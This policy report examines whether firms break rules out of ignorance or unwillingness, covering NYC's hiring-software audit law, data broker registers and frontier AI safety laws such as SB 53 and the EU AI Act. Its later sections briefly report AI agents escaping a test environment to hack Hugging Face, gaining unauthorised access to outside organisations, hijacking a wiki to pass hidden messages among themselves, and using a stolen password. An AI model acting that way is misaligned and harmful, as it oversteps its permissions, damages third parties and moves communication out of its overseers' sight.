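The electroplaters had between one and 117 employees. Ninety percent of them thought the threat of fines and prison was a powerful motivator in their industry, and 60% believed a company had to comply or close down. Yet only two of the 17 had taken an important environmental measure because of a penalty on somebody else. They said they did not react to such news because it often reached them second-hand without enough detail to act on, the other company did different work, or they saw the offender as a crook unlike themselves.

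Few of the smaller companies had weighed the odds of a fine against the cost of complying. Most assumed that an inspector would eventually find any breach and that the penalty could put them out of business, so they did what a new regulation required. Gunningham and colleagues call this "implicit general deterrence". One small electroplater told them, "I don't know all the rules. I do what I think is right," and relied on inspectors to point out what was wrong.

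Large chemical companies, with more than 1,000 employees, worried less about fines. One manager called the fines minimal and said the publicity was what hurt, because it suggested a badly run plant. Eight of the 17 chemical companies, six of them large, credited reputation or publicity for their industry's improvement, but none of the electroplaters did. Most of the large companies treated the law as a minimum and went beyond it.

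These interviews suggest that ignorance is more likely to explain a breach by a small firm than one by a large firm. A large company with a compliance department has usually heard of the rule, so its breach is more often deliberate, or a mistake in a part of the business that the department does not monitor.

The interviews probably understate how many owners weigh the gains from breaking the rules against the risk of being caught. Fewer than half of the electroplaters approached took part, and an owner who cheats has little reason to discuss it with a researcher. One manager did say that most owners wanted to make a certain amount of money and get out. The electroplaters' belief that resistance is futile also depended on inspections, which each of them received at least once a year. A furniture shop that ignores the GDPR may never be inspected, so its owner could learn that the law applies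 and still decide to take the risk.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it can be to tell ignorance from unwillingness. Since July 2023 the city has required employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day for later ones.

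Under the DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Suppose two banks buy the same software, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. One rejects everybody below 60. The other shows the score to a recruiter, who gives it the same weight as the interview. Only the first bank needs an audit. Neither the applicants nor the company that sold the software can see how each bank uses the score.

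For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits in autumn 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had published an audit. The share among employers in general is probably lower, because the researchers had included some employers they already knew had published one. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

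Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers the law covered, so the 95% without a known audit were not necessarily breaking it. If 10% of the employers used a tool in a way that required an audit, the 14 audits would mean that about half of those complied. If 50% used one that way, only about one in ten complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

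They list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The last column of the table gives the predicted effect of a friendly letter explaining the law.

| Reason for finding nothing | Does the employer know of the law? | Likely effect of a letter |
|---|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | Perhaps | None |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | No | It checks whether it needs an audit |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Yes | Some, if the decision was an honest mistake |
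| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes | Little |
| It has an audit and keeps it private | Yes | None |
| It notifies candidates by email or post | Yes | None |
| It published the documents where they are hard to find | Yes | It may move them |

An employer may also have stopped using its tool because of the law. Such an employer understands the law and obeys it, but from outside it looks like one that has never heard of it. One company told the researchers it had stopped using its tool for its New York jobs, and the headline of Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that others reacted similarly.

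### Evidence of avoidance and of honest mistakes

Some employers clearly knew the law and did not publish their audits. *Auditing Work*, a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), reports that several auditors described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then kept the audit private.

Employers had a good reason not to publish their bias audits. An audit reports an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects one group with how often it selects the most favoured group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look, so an employer that publishes 0.70 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The city's fines are at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that a federal or private lawsuit can cost much more.

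The published audits fit this explanation. Only nine of their 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors had said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and it did not answer when the researchers asked about it. But it may have taken the audit down because it stopped using the tool in New York.

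Other employers may have misread the law. Some published statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, implying that this exempted them, but the law also covers a tool if its score counts for more than any other factor. Columbia News Service made the same error when it told readers that the law applied to employers that depended solely on AI. A personnel manager who read that article could sincerely believe that having a recruiter look at each application was enough to keep the firm outside the law. But a lawyer looking for a way out of the law might also publish a statement that the firm did not rely solely on automated tools.

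Asking employers directly did not settle whether they were ignorant or unwilling. The researchers contacted them through Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, which could be true, a mistake or a convenient excuse. The replies also cannot show how many employers had been unaware of the law, because the message had just told them about it.

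Ignorance of the rule is probably more common than the sample suggests. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, and some were among the country's leading providers of internships. Such employers often have lawyers who keep track of new rules. A restaurant group that uses software to screen applicants for kitchen jobs is less likely to have one.

### The state's audit of the city

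In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the DCWP enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. The state's auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Even a perfect hotline would not have brought in many more complaints, because applicants rarely know whether a tool scored their application or how much the score counted.

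The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers and a civil liberties group had already identified all 32 as having published audits. These companies had heard of the law and acted on it, so the 17 problems are evidence of poor audits and missing details, not of why other employers had published nothing.

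The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to find any, because it had examined only companies that had published audits and waited for complaints about the rest. It accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up other ways of finding violations. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

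The city had also done little to inform employers. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page lists three round tables, one each for employers, workers' advocates and auditors, all in the same week of May 2023. The department corrected its slides in June to make clear that candidates must receive notice ten business days before an employer uses a tool. An employer who attended in May and did not check the slides again may still misunderstand the notice requirement. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the state's auditors found little outreach after that.

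Wright and colleagues propose changing the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says the score has. Both banks in the earlier example would then need an audit, and a missing audit would be much better evidence of a breach. The change would also cover employers that barely look at the score, and some of them would reasonably object to paying for an audit.

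Other states define the scope of their laws differently. Changes to Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 require employers to tell staff when they use AI for hiring and certain other decisions, and Cunningham and Witt describe the definition of AI as expansive. That leaves less room to argue about scope, although the state has postponed its rules on how to give notice. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers there will again have to judge how much weight a score carries.

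### Data brokers on one list and missing from another

When a firm is missing from one register, checking whether it appears on another can narrow down the reasons. Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon require data brokers to register. Data brokers are companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with, such as a firm that compiles addresses and shopping habits for advertisers. In 2025 two US privacy groups, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the four registers. For each state, they found roughly 300 to 500 companies that had registered in at least one of the other three but not in that state.

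A company on Vermont's register has already recognised that it is a data broker under at least one law. Small firms often get this kind of judgement wrong with the GDPR. If the company is missing from the Texas register, the reason is therefore less likely to be that it misunderstood its own business. It may not know that Texas has such a law, but a company that has dealt with one register could be expected to check for others.

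Some of the missing companies may have lawful reasons for not registering, as the privacy groups acknowledged. The states define brokers differently, and in Texas the definition depends partly on how much of a company's revenue comes from such data. A company may also have no data on Texans, or may have left the business since it registered in Vermont.

A broker that knows about the rule also has reasons not to register. California charges brokers several thousand dollars a year, and a public register makes it easier for people to find a company and ask it to delete their data.

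The comparison misses brokers that are in none of the four registries. One example would be a small company that sells lists of new parents to nappy manufacturers and thinks of itself as a marketing agency. Such a company is more likely to be unaware that the rules apply to it than the companies the privacy groups found.

### A letter without a threat

Researchers could measure how much non-compliance comes from ignorance by telling some non-compliant firms about the rule and seeing what they do. They would first need a list of firms that the rule appears to cover but that have not complied. They would then write to a randomly chosen half of them.

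The letter would explain what the law requires, why the firm seems to be covered, how to comply and whom to ask. It would not mention fines or investigations. Firms in the other half would get nothing until the study ended.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 brokers are registered in another state but not in California, and 150 of them receive the letter. Three months later, 45 of those 150 (30%) have registered in California, compared with nine (6%) of the 150 that received nothing. The letter would have led about 24% of the firms that received it to register, give or take eight percentage points for chance. Firms that knew the law and had decided to ignore it would have learned nothing from the letter, so most of that 24% were probably willing to comply.

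Not all willing firms are ignorant, though. Some may have known about the register and forgotten the deadline, and others may have registered because somebody had noticed them. To check, the researchers could send half of the recipients only a short reminder of the deadline, without explaining who counts as a data broker. Both letters would show a firm that somebody was watching, but only the longer one would help a firm that did not know the law covered it. If 30% registered after the longer letter and 20% after the reminder, the explanation would account for ten percentage points. With only 75 firms in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that large, so the researchers would need several hundred in each, perhaps from all four states.

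Of the firms that did nothing, some would be unwilling to comply, some would be outside the law, and some would never have opened the letter. To help separate these groups, the researchers could write again to a random half of the firms that had received the explanation but not registered, this time mentioning California's fine of $200 a day. Firms that registered only after the second letter would probably have known enough to register earlier but lacked a reason to.

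The sender matters, because a letter from a regulator implies a threat even if the text does not. The electroplaters assumed that every regulation was backed by penalties, and many firms would read a polite note from a privacy agency the same way. A university would be a better sender, and the German website owners often acted on researchers' messages that did not mention fines. However, firms might take a university's letter about their legal duties less seriously than a regulator's, and the test would then make them look more unwilling than they are.

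The same test would be harder to run on Local Law 144. An audit takes time and money, so three months would be too short. An employer might also respond by giving the software's score less weight, which would be lawful but would not show on its website. The letter would have to ask employers which tools they used and what they had changed, and some would not answer truthfully.

Employment agencies would be a practical place to start, because the law covers them, Wright and colleagues found no audits from any of them, and the city already knows where many of them are. In one week of February 2026, during a crackdown on predatory employment agencies, the department sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered businesses (DCWP, 2026). It also carried out inspections and took legal action, and it called the notices industry-wide, so there was probably no comparable group of agencies that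 did not receive one. A university could send a letter about hiring software to half the addresses on a similar list and use the other half as a comparison group.

The test's results would be easier to interpret if it ran soon. Sam Levine became commissioner of the DCWP in early 2026. He has more staff and a larger budget than the department had when it answered the state's auditors, and he has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the hiring tools they use before the department calls. Once employers expect an investigation, a friendly letter about Local Law 144 will look like the start of one, and those that respond may do so out of fear.

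## Do frontier AI developers learn of rules as other firms do?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are much less likely to overlook a law than a restaurant owner, who can run security cameras for years without learning that data protection law covers them. Frontier developers employ lawyers who follow new legislation, and legislators had these companies in mind when they wrote it. So far the largest developers seem to know which laws cover them, but they dispute or resist some of the requirements. Smaller companies that a law only just covers, and employees of the large ones, are more likely to be unaware of it.

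### Who the laws cover

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it through repeated calculation. Recent laws impose duties when the number of these calculations, called operations, exceeds a set level, the compute threshold.

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any company that trains a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applies from the start of training if the company intends to use that much. Companies it covers must publish a short report with each new model. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

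Frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers". They must publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A large developer that breaks the law or its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no such penalty for smaller developers.

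New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can use the same documents for both. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for large developers, who will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

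Illinois's SB 315 has the same two tiers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act doesn't say how general a model has to be, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

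The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amending law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems did not change these dates.

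| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | How the authorities learn of a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No registration, but large developers send in regular risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same two tiers | Large developers register |
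| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | The same two tiers | Large developers publish audit results |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Providers above 10²³ operations, with more duties above 10²⁵ | Providers above 10²⁵ notify the Commission |

All four laws leave it to the company to work out that it is covered, as the GDPR and NIS2 do.

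### The case that ignorance is not a problem

No company passes 10²⁶ operations by accident, because a training run that large takes a lot of computing and somebody has to approve the budget. If a data-centre chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is a rough but reasonable figure, the training would take about 3,200 years on one chip, or almost four months on 10,000 chips. The Commission's guidelines rely on this planning. Under them, a company should estimate its total before the main training run begins and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵.

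The large developers also knew the rules were coming. SB 53 states that publishing safety frameworks was already industry practice among the major ones, so the law largely required what they already did. They did not write the bill, which the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored, according to the California Legislature. But a company that follows a bill to oppose it learns its scope as well as a supporter does, as the Austrian chamber probably did with NIS2. In Europe, anyone could comment on the planned guidelines during a month-long consultation in 2025.

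Regulators can talk to each large developer individually, which the German cybersecurity agency could not do with 30,000 organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the Commission had been in close dialogue with some developers for months before it could penalise anyone, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

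The pattern by company size also suggests that ignorance of the rules does not explain AI developers' reluctance to share information. In most surveys of the GDPR, larger firms knew more about the law. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers of AI models had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data.

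This case is much weaker for the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ operations. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be. One company can own many of these models, but far more companies can reach 10²³ than 10²⁶. At the same chip speed, about 40 chips could reach 10²³ in a month.

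A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether their models are covered. That is true of most chatbots, but other cases take judgement because the Commission treats the number of operations used in training only as an indication. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not covered if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model can be covered even if it was trained with fewer than 10²³.

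### Modifying somebody else's model

Many companies download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can copy, and train it further on their own data instead of building one from scratch. A law firm might do this with contracts. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

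Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Because this is above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If the start-up uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it further, which is more than a third of the original amount, it becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it must also assess risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. It would not become a provider if it used only 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

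The answer can change if the original developer has not disclosed how much computation it used. If the start-up cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use 10²⁵ instead, the threshold for systemic risk. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the start-up that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations would then be a provider.

| Operations used for the modification | Original figure known (limit 10²⁵) | Original figure unknown and impossible to estimate (limit about 3.3 × 10²⁴) |
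|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁴ | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Provider | Provider |

A start-up could also miscount its own operations. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the computation used to generate private artificial training data, even if the company later discarded the data. If the start-up uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the further training and 5 × 10²⁴ to generate practice questions for the model, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is over the limit. An engineer who thinks "training" means only the final step would report the first number and conclude that the company was not covered.

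Few start-ups are likely to make this mistake at present. At the same chip speed, 10²⁵ operations would take 1,000 chips almost four months, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a company that modifies a model to become a provider. The Commission expects the number of such companies to rise as companies use more computation to modify models.

Smaller models may be the greater concern. If the original is a general-purpose model without systemic risk, and nobody outside the developer can tell how much computation it took, a company that modifies it becomes a provider under the AI Act when the modification uses more than a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Thirteen chips could reach that in a month. A translation company that rented 13 chips might not have a lawyer who reads Commission guidelines, and it could easily think of itself as a customer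 rather than a provider. Its duties would be light, since it would have to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary would need to cover only the data it added.

California's law would not cover the start-up that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Even with the original training included, the total is 4.2 × 10²⁵, less than half of the state's threshold. A founder who had read only about the American laws would reasonably conclude that the company was too small for such rules to apply.

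### Developers abroad and start-ups close to a threshold

As written, the California, New York and Illinois laws each cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The EU rules also apply to providers wherever they are based, and a provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there before offering its model.

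A developer can come under the EU rules because of a customer's decision. Suppose a company in Seoul licenses a general-purpose model to a software firm in Brazil, which builds it into an app and launches the app in Portugal. Under the guidelines, the Korean company becomes the model's provider in the EU, although it has never sold anything there. If it had clearly excluded the EU market when it licensed the model, the Brazilian firm would have become the provider instead. Either company might learn this only when the other's lawyer or the AI Office contacted it.

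Companies that sell compliance services have a reason to look for such developers. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler's company, for example, acts as an EU representative for AI providers. But it can help only providers that have heard of the duty or that it finds, and it may never find a small laboratory that uploads its model to a public website.

A start-up close to a threshold may not notice when its notification period begins. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk of 10²⁵. After disappointing test results, the engineers decide to add 3 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. This brings the planned total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of it becoming known that the model will pass the threshold, so the period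 starts when the engineers change the plan. The engineers may not tell whoever handles legal matters, and the company may not have anyone in that role.

A company can also miss a rule that depends on revenue. California's SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that have the same owner. A laboratory with a frontier model and $30 million in revenue is a small developer. If a retail group with $2 billion in revenue buys a controlling stake, the laboratory appears to become a large developer, which must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its risk assessments. The retailer's lawyers may know employment and consumer law very well but have never heard of SB 53.

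A growing company faces a similar surprise without a takeover. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, possibly before its accountants have finished the 2028 accounts. Illinois's audit requirement would then apply from 1 April. By that date the company needs an auditor who, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, must have proven competence in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the company.

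California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

Ignorance of the law would do less harm in California than in the EU, because California penalizes only large developers. But a small developer that has never heard of the law would still fail to report an incident, and the state may not know the company exists.

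### Employees who do not know that an event is reportable

A company can know a law well even if the employee who sees an incident does not. Suppose a security engineer at a large developer notices that, during a test, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) has used a stolen password to log into another company's server. The engineer blocks the connection, fixes the settings and closes the ticket. Whether anyone has to report the event depends on legal definitions the engineer has probably never seen.

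The event would probably not be reportable in California. The state's definition covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, and catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The AI Office's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and the theft of the model's parameters, and the Office expects providers to report them "without undue delay".

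SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in two ways. For the company's duty to report, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. In the section that protects whistleblowers, it also counts if it leads to property damage. An employee who checks the whistleblower section could wrongly conclude that the company has to report an event to the state.

California requires developers to inform employees of their rights to report dangers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are the most likely to know the rules already, and the requirement may not cover others, such as a night-shift engineer.

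Even specialist lawyers writing for well-resourced clients can pass on a rule inaccurately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) contains a small error. It describes Illinois as going beyond California by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process, monthly updates for the employee who made the report, and quarterly summaries for directors, but California's SB 53 already requires all three. A compliance manager in San Francisco who relied on that comparison could delay creating a process that the company should have had since January 2026.

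In Europe, developers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice written by independent experts. One of its commitments requires developers of models with systemic risk to decide who inside the company oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them, and who checks that the others are doing their jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret that commitment, concentrating on the allocation of responsibilities because that is where clarification is most needed. It appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the duties began. A developer that had not decided who owned a risk would probably have struggled to tell its engineers whom to contact about it.

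OpenAI's report on a German wiki may be an example of such a delay. The company's agents had taken over the dormant wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* puts the event in the spring and notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report. If the report came months later, the employees who first noticed the event may not have recognised it as a serious incident. The company could also have discovered the event late or argued over whether it counted.

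### What developers have done so far

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta announced it would not sign. Meta's refusal hardly suggests that it was unaware of the rules. A provider that does not sign must show the AI Office that it complies in some other way, and can expect more requests for information. In August 2026 the Commission published a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

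Ignorance of the rule more plausibly explains the missing summaries of training data. Providers of new models have had to publish a summary since August 2025, but Euractiv reports that many published only sketchy information or none. In August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 AI companies about their compliance with copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, it contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered earlier informal requests.

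Companies that ignored an informal request had at least received one. Some of the others may not have known about the form, perhaps because they had modified a small model and did not consider themselves providers. The companies' replies could help show which of them did not know. A company that publishes a summary within weeks of the letter may not have known that it had to. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. A company that still does not answer can hardly claim that it did not know.

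The letters resemble the direct contact that Germany has begun under NIS2, but the AI Office could find the recipients more easily. Most AI companies advertise their models, so anyone can list them and check which ones lack a summary. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk. Mätzler's company sells help with these requests, but it also sees them first-hand.

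The first public allegation under SB 53 was that a developer had not followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and that its framework required special safeguards to keep such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging research. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

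OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It also pointed to the safety report released with the model, which described more narrowly when the safeguards were necessary. Since SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, OpenAI had in effect written part of the rule that now bound it. It knew that the law covered it, but still disagreed with an outside reader about what it had promised. Other developers could learn from the dispute to check their own frameworks for vague promises, much as factory managers check their logs after hearing of a fine.

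The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

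Virkkunen disclosed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

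Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One reason may be that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are put on the market. A developer testing an agent that runs on an unreleased model could therefore argue that it has no duty to report yet. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because they date a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. This is again a question of coverage, but large legal departments can argue over it for years, and more publicity for the Act would not settle it.

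The authorities still depend heavily on what developers tell them. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. In August the AI Office opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Business customers could be a useful source because they have often asked their suppliers for the documentation the law requires, so they know which suppliers have none.

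The AI Office may not have enough staff to find the smaller providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office is short of staff, it will probably spend its time on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents are more dangerous and make the news.

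New York's register will have a similar bias. It is for large developers, which are so few that a missing one would be easy to notice. Davis Polk explains that a start-up that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still publish a report on the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. That start-up won't be on the register, so if it has never heard of the RAISE Act, state officials will have to find it some other way.

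## Designing frontier AI safety obligations that firms act on

If a start-up trains a frontier model and never hears of the RAISE Act, the legislators who wrote it are partly responsible. Legislators decide how a company can tell that a law covers it, whether an official will write to the company, and whether anyone else must tell it about the rule. Researchers have hardly studied how these choices affect AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from data protection, tax, pollution and pensions, so it can only suggest which designs are promising.

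### A test that a company can run before training

A scope test can depend on the computation that goes into a model, the money a company spends, or what the finished model can do. A laboratory that reserves 2,000 chips for 90 days, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, will use about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It can tell from its order that the run will pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk but stay far below the American one.

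*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for this test. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so a law can require precautions during training, such as protection against theft. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the company's code or data. The paper accepts that computation is a crude proxy for risk and recommends it only as an initial filter, before regulators examine what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position.

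In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), AI policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan favor regulating companies rather than models. They point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A law based on computation also has to say whether to count the computation used for failed runs, for producing artificial training data and for the learning a model does after release. If two states answer differently, a company could be covered in one and not in the other.

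As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier. A finance director could run this test, and would need to do so only once a year.

However, a spending test would miss developers that train powerful models on smaller budgets. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimated that renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, and the price of computation was halving roughly every two years. A company could therefore pass the American threshold while spending less than a tenth of the suggested spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare small companies, but a small company could still train a dangerous model. Their test also requires interpretation because it counts only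 spending on broadly capable models. A video platform that spends $1.2 billion on AI, some of it to recommend videos, would have to work out how much of that spending counts.

A capability test comes closest to measuring danger. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a US federal bill that would cover a model if it "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. A government board would set and revise the tests. But a company cannot test a model it has not trained, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities.

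| Scope test | Records the company needs | Can it answer before training? | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Chip orders and running times | Yes, with an estimate | Small models that are unusually capable |
| Yearly spending | Accounts and budget | Yes | Low-cost developers |
| Capability | Test results | No | Abilities that nobody tested for |

The evidence favours using computation or spending to decide whether a company must register, and capability tests to decide which heavier duties apply. New York employers often argued that they were outside a law whose scope depended on how much weight a score carried, and German lawyers cannot say what makes an activity "negligible" under NIS2. A number in the company's own records leaves less room for such mistakes. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has compared how accurately firms apply two scope tests to the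 same duty.

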